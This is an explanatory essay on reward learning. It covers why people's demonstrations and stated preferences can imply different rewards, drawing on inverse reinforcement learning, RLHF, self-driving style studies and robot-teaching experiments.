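# When people's demonstrations and stated preferences disagree: causes, evidence and consequences for reward learning

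## How does a machine infer what someone wants from demonstrations and from comparisons?

Reward learning is the part of machine learning concerned with inferring a person's goal from what they do and say, so that a machine can act on it. Engineers use it when they cannot write the goal down themselves. The forms in which people give information about what they want are called feedback types, and most of the work uses two of them. A demonstration is a record of a person doing the task, such as driving a route or writing an answer. A comparison is a person's judgment of which of two results is better.

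The two can point in different directions even when they come from one person. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants the healthy avocado toast and almost always eats the cake. A program that learns from her words will infer with confidence that she prefers toast. A program that learns from her meals will infer, just as confidently, that she prefers cake. Perhaps Alice only talks about toast to impress her friends, and the program that relied on her words failed to allow for that. Or perhaps she does want to eat better and takes the cake in moments of weakness, which the program that relied on her meals failed to allow for. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open which story is true. They claim only that at least one of the programs is confidently wrong. (Alice's remark is not strictly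 a comparison, but it is easy to turn into one: show her both plates and ask which is the better lunch.)

### Trajectories, features and reward functions

Whether a program learns from demonstrations or from comparisons, it needs a way to represent what a person wants. This is usually a reward function, a rule that scores trajectories by how well they serve what the person wants. A trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions, such as one drive or one robot movement. In the simplest version, the designer picks a list of features, which are measurable properties of a trajectory, and the program learns a weight for each one. The reward function multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results.

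Learning the weights is useful for tasks like driving. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) chose driving as a task that an expert can easily demonstrate, even though people may struggle to specify exactly how to trade one aim off against another.

Different weights can reverse which of two options scores higher. In another example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, an assistant has to book Alice a flight, and the options (at toy prices) run from $1 and nine hours to $9 and one hour. Alice has said she wants the shortest flight, which the assistant translates into weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past bookings lean towards cheap flights, which gives −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. Under the weights from her words, the one-hour flight scores −18 and the nine-hour flight −82. Under the weights from her bookings, the two scores swap.

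### From demonstrations to a reward function

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses trial and error to find behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out three algorithms for this problem, all of which assume that the person behaves optimally.

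People don't, of course. If a learner took optimality literally, one missed exit would rule out every reward function that favours short trips. So researchers moved to a softer assumption, the Boltzmann rule, under which people usually pick good options and sometimes pick worse ones:

P(trajectory) = exp(β × reward of that trajectory) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over all available trajectories

β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. With β = 1, each extra point of reward multiplies the odds of choosing a trajectory by about 2.7, so mistakes are common when options have similar rewards and become rarer as the gap widens. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) report in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier projects often left β at 1 or fixed one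 value for every feedback type, although a learner can also fit it to data.

The rule is part of the human model, the learner's assumption about how a person's wants produce their actions and answers. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives some justification for the rule by deriving it for a person who on average comes within some fixed distance of the best available reward, while assuming as little else as possible about them. A larger distance gives a smaller β.

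Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested the method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They collected GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 drivers over 12 weeks and divided them into about 13,000 trips. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. Their algorithm adjusted the weights on these features until the model's predicted routes contained, on average, the same amount of each feature as the drivers' routes. On trips not used for fitting, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a model that assumed everyone takes the quickest route. The gain was modest, and the weights describe the drivers as a group rather than individually.

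The modeller also has to decide what the person is choosing between. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes, two of which share their first turn. If drivers choose among whole routes, each route should get a third of the traffic. If they choose one turn at a time, judging each turn by the best route it leaves open, the route with its own first turn should get half and the other two a quarter each. Fitting the two models to the same traffic would therefore give different weights.

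### From comparisons to a reward function

People can easily recognise some behaviour that is nearly impossible for them to demonstrate, such as good movement by a robot whose body is nothing like a human one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) addressed such cases in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game. Viewers picked the better clip, called a tie, or declined to compare them, taking three to five seconds on average. The system fitted a reward function to their answers, trained the robot or game player on that function, and showed people new clips to compare. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

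To get from answers to rewards, Christiano and colleagues used a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired judgments:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β × reward of A) ÷ [exp(β × reward of A) + exp(β × reward of B)]

This is the Boltzmann rule with only two options. Christiano and colleagues leave out β, which amounts to setting it to 1. They liken the rule to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the rule with the binary logit, a standard economists' model of choice. The learner looks for the reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable. The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding ten points to every trajectory doesn't change the probabilities.

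### Every feedback type as a choice

Jeon and colleagues built a general theory that explains why the two formulas are similar. In their account, a person who gives any kind of feedback makes a reward-rational choice, which means that the person chooses from a set of options and tends to pick one with a higher reward. To use a new type of feedback, a designer has to specify the options and which trajectory, or range of trajectories, each option stands for.

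The options in a comparison are easy to identify because they are the two clips on the screen. In a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have performed, though nobody lists them. An off switch also gives a person watching a robot two options, pressing it or leaving it alone. Pressing it stands for the trajectory in which the robot stops where it is, and leaving it alone stands for whatever the robot was about to do. A press is then evidence that stopping has the higher reward.

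A combined learner infers one reward function from two or more feedback types. Once every type has the same form, the learner can simply multiply the probabilities together. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still models demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops this way. This requires the strong assumption that the same reward function lies behind both the person's driving and their answers. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the treatment of demonstrations. Nobody observes the set of options the person chose from, so the designer may include a better trajectory that was never available. The learner will then treat the person as having rejected it.

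### How language models use both

Developers of language models adopted the two types of feedback one after the other. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard description, based on how OpenAI built InstructGPT. The developers hired 40 contractors as annotators, people paid to write example answers or judge outputs for training. The annotators first wrote good answers to prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Annotators then ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the developers used the rankings to train a reward model, a language model that outputs a score instead of text. In the last stage, the developers used reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned model to earn high scores on another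 31,000 prompts. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that developers usually add a penalty at this stage to keep the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

The model copies the demonstrations, and no stage in this sequence infers a reward function from them. The comparisons alone determine the score. If the annotators write one kind of answer and prefer another, nothing in the process detects the contradiction. Reinforcement learning moves the model towards the answers they prefer, while the answers they wrote still influence it through the starting point and the penalty.

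Training has changed a good deal since InstructGPT. In the September 2026 version of the book, Lambert describes leading models as trained over many rounds, with further reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The example answers for supervised fine-tuning now come largely from other models, so language models rely less on human demonstrations than they did in 2022. Learning from preferences remains a standard part of training.

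### A lane change with two answers

The disagreement is easier to follow in an example small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a driver is teaching a car to change lanes, and there are only two ways to do it. Each way is described by two features, the time it saves and the gap it leaves to the car behind, both in arbitrary units.

| Lane change | Time saved | Gap left | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
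| Fast | 2 | 0 | 2 × weight on time |
| Cautious | 0 | 2 | 2 × weight on gap |

Let d be the weight on time minus the weight on gap. The fast change then beats the cautious one by 2d points, and with β = 1 the Boltzmann rule gives

P(fast) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2d))

The driver makes 100 lane changes, and 88 of them are fast. Setting d = +1 in the formula gives 88%, so the demonstrations imply that time matters more. The driver then compares clips of the two manoeuvres side by side 100 times, and picks the cautious one as better 88 times. With only two options, the Bradley-Terry rule is the same formula, so the comparisons give d = −1, the opposite sign from the demonstrations.

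### What counts as a systematic conflict

A systematic conflict exists when two types of feedback imply different rewards no matter how much data the learner collects. The term applies when the same person or group supplies both types. If some people drive and others judge the clips, a gap may only reflect different tastes. Averaging over many people doesn't remove the difficulty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral human preference. The result depends on whom the developers sampled and how they combined the answers.

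Random error can look like a conflict when data are scarce. A driver whose d really is +1 will still choose the cautious clip in at least two of three comparisons about 4% of the time. More data reduces this error but does not close the gap in the example. With 100 records of each type, the standard error on each estimate of d is about 0.15, and with 10,000 it is about 0.015, but the two estimates remain 2 apart. Assuming that the driver is noisier widens the gap. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however obvious the choice. With that allowance, the 88% in the example would imply a d of about 1.24 in size instead of 1. Halving β would double the size of d to 2. Noise of this kind pulls choices towards an even split but never past it, so allowing for more of it makes both estimates larger in size without changing their signs.

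Ambiguity is a different problem, in which several reward functions fit the same data equally well, and more data doesn't always resolve it. Researchers noticed this early in inverse reinforcement learning. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a simple example: a reward function that scores everything the same makes any behaviour optimal, including whatever the person did. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), even perfect knowledge of a person's best course of action does not determine the rewards, because actions alone do not separate immediate gains from those the person expects later. In the lane example, weights of 1 on time and 0 on gap give d = +1, and so do weights of 3 and 2. To tell them apart, the learner would need a comparison with another option, such as a manoeuvre that saves no time and leaves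 no gap. The person would choose the fast change over it 88% of the time under the smaller weights and 99.8% of the time under the larger ones.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity about what someone wants remains even with unlimited demonstrations or comparisons. They found that a person who makes mistakes in the Boltzmann pattern reveals more than a person who makes none. Picking A over B 60% of the time shows that A is slightly better, while picking it 99% of the time shows that it is much better. A flawless judge would pick A every time in both cases, which shows only that A is better, not by how much. This result depends on the mistakes following the Boltzmann formula, and Skalse and colleagues caution that human behaviour rarely fits such assumptions perfectly.

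They also prove that combining two sources with different ambiguities leaves a learner with fewer possible rewards, since each source rules out rewards that the other permits. This works because some reward function fits both sources. In the lane example none does, because the weights that fit the driving are those in which time exceeds gap by 1, and the weights that fit the answers are those in which gap exceeds time by 1.

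## How far apart are what people do and what they prefer to receive?

The driver who makes 88 fast lane changes and then picks the cautious clip 88 times is fictional. Real data of this kind are scarce because researchers have to record a person doing a task and then have the same person compare the recording with alternatives, ideally without knowing which recording is their own. Most of it comes from research on self-driving cars, where designers have often assumed that passengers want the car to drive the way they drive themselves. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) lists 20 earlier experiments on how people like to be driven. Only six of them replayed participants' own driving to them, with between 15 and 46 participants each.

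### Students who preferred a more cautious car

One of the six, *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017), tested the designers' assumption on 15 students. Each student drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator for 15 to 20 minutes. The students returned later to ride through parts of the course as passengers in four simulated cars. One car drove in the student's own recorded style, one drove defensively, one drove aggressively, and one copied another participant. The students did not know that their own driving was among the four. To keep them from recognising it, the researchers changed the scenery, reordered the tasks and smoothed the recordings. The students rated each car for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

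In Basu and colleagues' study, nine of the 15 students preferred a driving style other than their own on at least one of four driving tasks. The researchers scored each style's defensiveness from measurements such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns. Overall, the preferred styles were more defensive than the students' own (p = .0121, so a gap this large would appear about 1.2% of the time if there were no real difference). This p-value probably overstates the strength of the evidence, because it is based on about 60 pairs of scores from only 15 people, and students with tied favourites contributed extra pairs.

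The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks: passing a slow car while another came up fast in the next lane, and turning left after stopping at a light. On a third task, where the car ahead slowed and forced a lane change, the average preference was *more* aggressive than the students' own driving. Several students had left even more room than the defensive car did, so almost any other choice counted as more aggressive. One of them, riding in a car that copied their own driving, remarked that it had left more room than they probably would have.

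The experiment included so few styles that it shows roughly which direction the students preferred, but not what they would have chosen from a full range. Because of the smoothing, nobody rode in an exact copy of their own driving, although the distances between cars stayed the same. The simulator also did not move, which makes speed harder to feel.

### Some people do like their own driving

Haselberger and colleagues used a simulator that does move, and ten of their 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness. The remaining 32 steered along five kilometres of winding country road, supposedly to get to know the route, while the researchers secretly recorded them. The car controlled its own speed throughout, so participants contributed only the steering. They then rode in a replay of their drive and in three artificial styles, with settings based on measurements of real drivers. These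 are the average ratings:

| Ride | Comfort (out of 10) | Satisfaction (out of 10) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.40 | 8.34 | 3.95 |
| Always in the middle of the lane | 7.92 | 7.94 | 3.89 |
| Participant's own steering | 7.06 | 6.96 | 3.55 |
| Sporty | 5.80 | 5.73 | 3.04 |

One cautious driving style, used for everyone, scored more than a point higher than a replay of each participant's own driving. Opinions of the replay varied more than opinions of the cautious ride, though, so some participants must have liked their own driving quite well. Part of the gap may also come from participants' limited skill with an unfamiliar simulator, which affected the replay but not the artificial styles.

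Hartwich (2017), in *Supporting Older Drivers Through Emerging In-Vehicle Technologies*, did find that younger drivers preferred their own driving. Twenty drivers aged 25 to 35 and twenty aged 65 to 84 drove a simulated route. About six weeks later, they rode in replays of their own drive and those of two other participants. The younger group rated their own drives higher for comfort, enjoyment and acceptance, and signalled less discomfort on a handset while riding in them. The older group leaned towards the other participants' drives on all four measures. The faster a ride was than their own driving, the more they enjoyed it, as long as it kept to the speed limit.

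Hartwich's tests show that the two age groups differed, but not that each group had a reliable preference. Hartwich removed other people's drives if they were slightly too fast or needlessly slow, but did not screen participants' own drives in the same way. This biased the comparison toward other people's drives, so the younger group's preference for their own drives is more convincing than the older group's preference for other people's.

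A more flexible test uses cars that can drive more aggressively or more cautiously than the person they imitate. Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) built such cars in *MAVERIC* by training a neural network on 30 drivers and then recording 24 new participants on a simulated highway. The network summarised each participant's style in three numbers, which the researchers could shift in the direction associated with aggressive driving or away from it. Without any shift, the imitation matched participants' speed with about 94% accuracy and their time gap to the car ahead with about 80%.

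More than a quarter of the participants preferred the cautious version to the imitation, and more than a fifth preferred the aggressive one. Conscientious people tended to favour caution. People who described themselves as fast drivers tended to rate the aggressive car as more intelligent, competent and trustworthy than the imitation, the reverse of the average tendency among Basu's students. Schrum and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and with many correlations computed on 24 people, a few would look significant by chance. Some participants may also have disliked the network's errors rather than their own style. Still, if the gap differs in direction from person to person, a designer can't correct for it by making every car slightly more cautious than its owner.

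None of these experiments fitted separate reward functions to the driving and the ratings, so the distance between the two functions is unknown. Participants also drove the recorded route only once or twice, so any one person's gap could partly reflect an atypical drive. Showing a systematic conflict in one person would require repeated drives and repeated judgments. Atypical drives are less likely to explain an average that leans one way across a whole group.

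### Do people know how they drive?

One explanation for the gap is that people misperceive their own behaviour. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% of Basu's students gave their top rating to the car they thought drove most like them. How defensively they wanted the car to drive correlated strongly with how defensively they thought they drove (r = .86, where 1 is a perfect match). But 46% to 67% of the students, depending on the task, were wrong about which car drove most like them, and the style they believed was theirs correlated only weakly with their real style (r = .40). Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they *think* they drive.

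Other researchers have found that people know their own driving poorly. Only 18% of the participants in Haselberger's simulator clearly recognised their replayed steering, and 23% saw no resemblance. In a separate experiment on real roads, *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (Haselberger, Schick and Müller, 2024) compared 62 drivers' questionnaire answers about their driving style with measurements from an instrumented car. The answers correlated only modestly with the measurements, mainly with how hard and how abruptly people accelerated.

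It's less clear that misperception causes the preference. Basu's students judged both how much they liked a car and how much it resembled them, and someone who enjoys a ride may assume that it resembles their own driving. Liking would then cause the belief, which would explain the strong correlation. The students also rated rides they had experienced, so if they had wanted the driving they really do, they should have liked it whether or not they recognised it. Misperception can therefore explain why people are surprised by their own driving, but something else has to explain why they prefer a different kind. They might, for example, be judging by a standard they would like to meet.

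Surveys can roughly test whether people want a car to drive as they believe they drive. If they do, their descriptions of their own driving should match their descriptions of the car they want. Craig and Nojoumian, in *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, surveyed 352 people at Florida Atlantic University and online about their own speed, lane changes, following distance and similar habits, and then about what they would expect of a self-driving car. On a scale from 0 (cautious) to 1 (aggressive), people averaged 0.482 for their own driving and 0.381 for the car.

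In *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023) found a smaller gap in the same direction. They gave 103 people short written scenarios and asked how fast they would drive and how fast they would want a partly automated car to go. In all twelve combinations of road, weather and traffic, people wanted the car to go slightly slower than they would drive. On highways, the average speeds were about 118 km/h for their own driving and 114 km/h for the car.

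Neither survey includes demonstrations, so neither can measure how far people's actual driving differs from their actual preferences. But a gap remains even when people describe both how they drive and how they prefer to be driven, so misperception cannot be the whole explanation.

### The driver's seat and the passenger's seat

The other explanation is that driving and riding are different situations. Unlike a passenger, a driver can brake at any moment and knows what the car is about to do. Basu and colleagues cite research published in 1999 in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control. On this account, the demonstrations and the judgments can both be correct. The driver in the lane-change example may value time more than space when driving (d = +1) and space more than time when riding (d = −1). The error would then be in the learner's assumption that the same weights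 apply to both situations.

If this is right, the gap should depend on how much people trust whatever is driving, and the surveys suggest that it does. Delmas and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in automated cars from 1 to 5. On the line they fitted to the answers, people with the lowest trust wanted the car to go nearly 8 km/h slower than they would drive themselves, and people with the highest trust wanted almost exactly their own speed. Trust accounted for only about 15% of the variation. Craig and Nojoumian found no significant gap among respondents who trusted self-driving cars, though a gap is harder to detect in a subgroup than in the full sample.

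Trust can change, so it matters when passengers give their judgments. Haselberger and colleagues suggest that passengers may come to accept more aggressive driving as they get used to the technology. A car that learned its style from nervous first-time passengers might annoy the same people a year later, even though they had answered honestly and their own driving had not changed.

Hartwich's older drivers fit this account too, although their preference ran in the opposite direction. Hartwich attributes their slower driving to compensation for declining senses and slower reactions. An automated car doesn't have those limits, so a person can sensibly drive slowly and want to be driven faster. A learner that copied their driving would copy their caution even though the reason for it no longer applied.

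People may also like being driven for reasons unrelated to the car's driving style. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing*, drivers preferred a system that changed lanes for them, even though it followed a quite different path from the one they steered themselves. The researchers think this is because people would rather not have to intervene. If so, a preference for the automated ride is weak evidence about which path they consider better.

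The passenger explanation implies that designers should ask people how they want to be driven while they are being driven. Basu and colleagues similarly warn against relying on demonstrations alone, since people can easily show how they drive but may be unable to show the driving they want. Demonstrations would still be useful for other purposes, such as predicting how the same person will drive.

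The explanation's weakness is that it can fit almost any result after the fact. It fits younger drivers who like their own style, older drivers who want something faster and students who want something slower, as long as we can choose what changes for each group when they become passengers. The link with trust is better support because Delmas and colleagues predicted it in advance. They were only half right, though, because they wrongly expected the most trusting people to want the car to go faster than they would drive themselves.

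None of these experiments asked people both whether they meant to drive the way they did and whether they would want to be driven that way. A more decisive experiment would show people their own driving, tell half of them whose it is, and ask both questions. Drivers who misperceive their own driving should answer no to the first question, while those who want something different as passengers should answer yes to the first and no to the second.

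## How do limited skill and effort distort a demonstration?

Most drivers can drive a little more cautiously if they want to, but someone teaching a robot arm with a joystick has less choice. They may know exactly what the arm should do but be unable to make it do that, or find it too much work. Either way, their demonstration will differ from the one they would pick if they only had to watch.

Limited skill and effort distort the demonstration in different ways. A person with limited skill does the best they can:

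demonstration = the trajectory with the highest reward among those the person can produce

The learner usually assumes that the person could have produced any trajectory the robot is capable of.

A person who finds the task tiring may be able to produce every trajectory, but counts the cost of doing so:

demonstration = the trajectory with the highest (task reward − the person's cost of effort)

Limited skill and effort do not distort the answer when the same person compares two recordings. The person does not have to perform either trajectory, and watching the tiring one takes no more work than watching the easy one. The answer therefore depends only on the task reward, apart from the usual noise.

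### A laptop in the way

Suppose someone guides a robot arm by hand while it carries a cup of coffee across a desk. The direct path passes over a laptop, and a longer path avoids it. The person scores each path by subtracting 3 points for each unit of risk to the laptop. When they have to move the arm themselves, they also subtract 2 points for each unit of effort.

| Path | Risk | Effort | Score when demonstrating | Score when watching |
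|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | −3 − 2 = −5 | −3 |
| Detour | 0 | 3 | 0 − 6 = −6 | 0 |

The person demonstrates the direct path (−5, against −6 for the detour) but prefers to see the robot take the detour (0, against −3 for the direct path). They care about the laptop equally in both cases.

A learner whose reward function includes risk but not effort can explain the person's choices only through risk. With β = 1, the person demonstrates the direct path about 73% of the time, because its true reward is one point higher than the detour's. The learner therefore infers that a unit of risk is worth +1 instead of −3. A robot that maximised this inferred reward would pass over the laptop even if another path were just as short. In comparisons, the person picks the detour 95% of the time, which gives the correct value of −3. The conflict is systematic, so more demonstrations only make the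 learner more certain of the wrong sign.

Adding an effort term helps but isn't enough on its own, because the demonstrations show only that twice the effort cost exceeds the risk penalty by 1. That fits an effort cost of 2 and a risk penalty of 3, but also an effort cost of 0.5 and a risk penalty of 0, which would mean the person has no concern for the laptop. The learner can tell these explanations apart by using the comparisons, or by watching the person choose between a short and a long path with no laptop nearby. It must then leave the person's effort out of the robot's reward. Otherwise the robot will take the direct path to avoid effort that only a person would have to make.

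### Effort in human arm movements

People seem to take effort into account when they move. Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, asked 20 people to close their eyes and touch a vertical bar at any height they liked, starting from five postures. Letting them choose the height was useful because their path to the bar would depend on which cost they were minimizing, such as energy or jerkiness.

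The researchers recorded 2,000 movements and inferred the costs behind them with inverse optimal control, which is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning. Their program gave trial weights to eight candidate costs, computed the best movement under those weights, measured its distance from the person's average movement, and adjusted the weights until the match stopped improving. On average, mechanical energy made up about 40% of the recovered cost and smoothness of joint motion about 35%.

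These percentages depend on the task and the candidate costs. In *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement*, a cost based on energy alone missed the recorded hand positions by 15.5 cm on average. A combined cost missed by 5.5 cm, but a cost based only on the form of the movement did about as well, at 6.2 cm. A good fit from a model with an effort term is therefore weak evidence that effort shaped the movement.

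Both experiments concern people moving their own arms. The closest evidence for the watching half of the laptop example is *Inferring individual evaluation criteria for reaching trajectories with obstacle avoidance* (Iwane, Billard and Millán, 2023). Seventeen people watched a robot arm move past a wine glass and released a joystick to stop it when it seemed to come too close. They consistently stopped the arm when it took a short path near the glass and let it continue on longer, safer paths. The researchers did not compare this with how the same people reached past a glass themselves, so the experiment can't show that watching made them more tolerant of long paths.

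Skill and effort can also be hard to tell apart. Healy, Berniker and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning vs. minding*, reanalysed an experiment in which people reached for a target while a robotic handle pushed their hand sideways. Late in training, older adults still strayed 1.2 cm from a straight line and younger adults 0.55 cm. The older adults might have learned less, or they might have minded the effort of correcting the error more. The fitted models were consistent with younger adults having learned anywhere from 65% to 90% of the new forces, and older adults 60% to 85%.

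In the simplest version of Healy and colleagues' model, with its constants set to 1, a person corrects errors with strength

K = L + √(L² + q)

where L is the share of the task they have learned and q is how much they mind error relative to effort. Someone who has learned everything and has q = 1 corrects with strength 2.41. Someone who has learned half of it and has q = 3.41 corrects with the same strength, so their movements are identical. A robot that records only movements has no way to distinguish these two people.

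### What the person could have done

A person's choice set is the set of options they pick from. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied what happens when a learner assumes the wrong one. Their example is a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Limited skill has the same effect as the shopper's limited attention.

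Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give the example of someone who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee and can't avoid spilling at least three quarters of it. For illustration, suppose the person can spill none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the cup, and the learner starts with even odds between a reward that subtracts a point for each quarter spilled and one that adds a point. If the learner assumes that all five outcomes were available, a single demonstration that spills three quarters makes it 88% confident (at β = 1) that the person likes spilling coffee. If it considers only the two outcomes the person could produce, spilling three quarters or all of the cup, the same demonstration makes it 73% confident that the person wants to avoid spilling.

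A robot learning from a person rarely knows what that person can do, so it matters which way it errs. Freedman and colleagues tested this with simulated people who chose routes across a grid containing lava. They sorted the robot's errors about which routes a person could choose into five classes, based on how the assumed set of routes overlapped with the real one and whether the best route was available to the person. They measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the real set. The median loss was zero in every class. The worst class had a mean loss of 2.06, about nine times the next highest, although a few extreme runs account for much of it.

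In those extreme runs, the learner inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. Suppose someone has only two routes, both through lava, and picks the one with slightly less. If the learner overlooks the other route and assumes that several better ones were available, the person seems to have picked the worst option, so the learner infers that they wanted to walk through lava. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a large choice set, which is more likely to include something worse than what the person did.

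Jonnavittula and Losey recommend the opposite. They prove that, for a person who always picks their best available option, a learner that assumes too many options can become certain of the wrong reward, while a learner that assumes too few will at worst learn nothing. If the learner considers only options the person had, the person's choice is still the best of them under their true reward, so the learner never rules that reward out. If it also considers options the person didn't have, one of those may be better under the true reward, which then no longer explains the choice.

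The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Jonnavittula and Losey's proof covers short lists of options the person could have taken, whereas the worst errors in Freedman and colleagues' simulations came from lists that left out some of those options and added ones the person could not reach. In the same simulations, the average loss was only 0.04 with short lists like those Jonnavittula and Losey recommend. It was 0.23 with lists that had all of the person's options plus a better, unreachable one, though with 24 runs per class this difference could easily be chance. The size of the list seems to matter less than whether it includes realistic ways of doing worse.

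Jonnavittula and Losey generate such a list from the demonstration itself. Their program adds noisier versions of it, versions that need fewer joystick inputs, and others in which the inputs change less often. They tested the program with ten students who taught a robot arm three tasks that the controls prevented them from doing properly. A standard method that assumed any trajectory was possible learned to copy the students' mistakes, while Jonnavittula and Losey's program came closer to the intended reward.

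The method works because the students were doing their best. Someone who tilts a cup to pour it out could give much the same demonstration, and the program might wrongly infer that they wanted it upright. Asking them to compare an upright cup with a tilted one would show which they wanted.

### People teaching robots

Recent robot-teaching experiments suggest that people often understand the goal and fail at the controls. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, had eight people teach a robot arm to pick up a peg, take a measurement with a probe and wrap a cable. The participants first did the tasks with one of their own hands, then taught the robot by guiding the arm, by joystick and by hand gestures. When the robot replayed the demonstrations, most failures came from slips and poor alignment rather than misunderstandings of the task. These are the results for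 the easiest and hardest tasks:

| Teaching method | Peg: successful replays | Cable: successful replays | Cable: average time to demonstrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding the arm | 88% | 58% | 24 s |
| Joystick | 99% | 53% | 65 s |
| Hand gestures | 93% | 49% | 75 s |

No method was easiest in every respect. Participants found guiding the arm the least mentally demanding and the joystick the least physically demanding.

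What operators see on screen can change their demonstrations. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) had people put a simulated mug in a box using a robot hand that followed their own. With the same display, novices succeeded in 53% of trials and experts in 90%. A separate group of novices, who saw the robot hand as a few dots with the thumb and index finger highlighted, succeeded in 74%. Only six novices used each display and their results varied widely, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Everyone had the same goal, but a learner that treated each failed trial as a choice would infer different goals for the different groups.

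Effort also depends on the equipment. *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models*, a survey from 2025, describes guiding a robot by hand as physically demanding work for skilled people, who are often scarce. In *Enabling Scalable Kinesthetic Teaching via Observer-based Hand-guiding with Active Support* (2026), a controller that actively assists the person's movements reduced physical effort for 16 participants and made agile movements easier. If effort influences which path people demonstrate, an arm that is easier to move should bring their demonstrations closer to the path they would choose if they were only watching. None of these experiments tested this, because none asked the demonstrators to compare their own recordings with alternatives.

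*Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) did collect comparisons of demonstrations. Researchers converted videos of people using their hands into robot movements. Ten viewers, who did not know which clips were which, preferred these movements to remote-controlled ones in about 70% of comparisons. All the clips showed successful attempts, so the viewers were judging how the robot moved rather than whether it succeeded. But the researchers had told them to look for stable and repeatable motion, so we can't tell what they would have valued unprompted.

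### Goals that nobody can demonstrate

Comparisons can teach behaviour that a person cannot demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons to teach Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip, land upright and repeat the movement. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and never had to control the leg. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Hopper learned a double backflip from 1,032 preferences collected in 34 minutes. Collection was faster because users compared groups of clips, so each judgment produced several preferences.

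Comparisons can also make poor demonstrations more useful. A robot trained with standard inverse reinforcement learning tends to perform poorly if its demonstrator does. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, instead ranked the demonstrations from worst to best and trained a neural network to give higher-ranked ones more reward. In the coffee example, someone might spill 95% of the cup on one attempt and 80% on another. If they rank the second attempt higher, the learner can infer that less spilling is better and aim to spill nothing, even though the person never managed to do so.

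Brown and colleagues trained AI players on eight Atari games, using 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained programs, ranked by their true scores. The AI players beat the best demonstration in seven of the games. In Breakout, the AI player averaged 221 points, while the best demonstration scored 32. When human novices gave the demonstrations, the AI players beat the best one in only three of five games.

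Extrapolation can also go wrong, since the network may reward anything that happens to increase with rank. In Pong it learned to reward long games that nobody clearly won, and in Hero the player scored zero, although the best demonstration had scored over 13,000.

### Judging takes skill too

A person can also be bad at judging, so comparisons are not necessarily a better signal than demonstrations. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to play each Atari game for five minutes before comparing clips, because it is often hard to tell what a game is about from short clips. In Q\*bert, the program trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because the clips were confusing.

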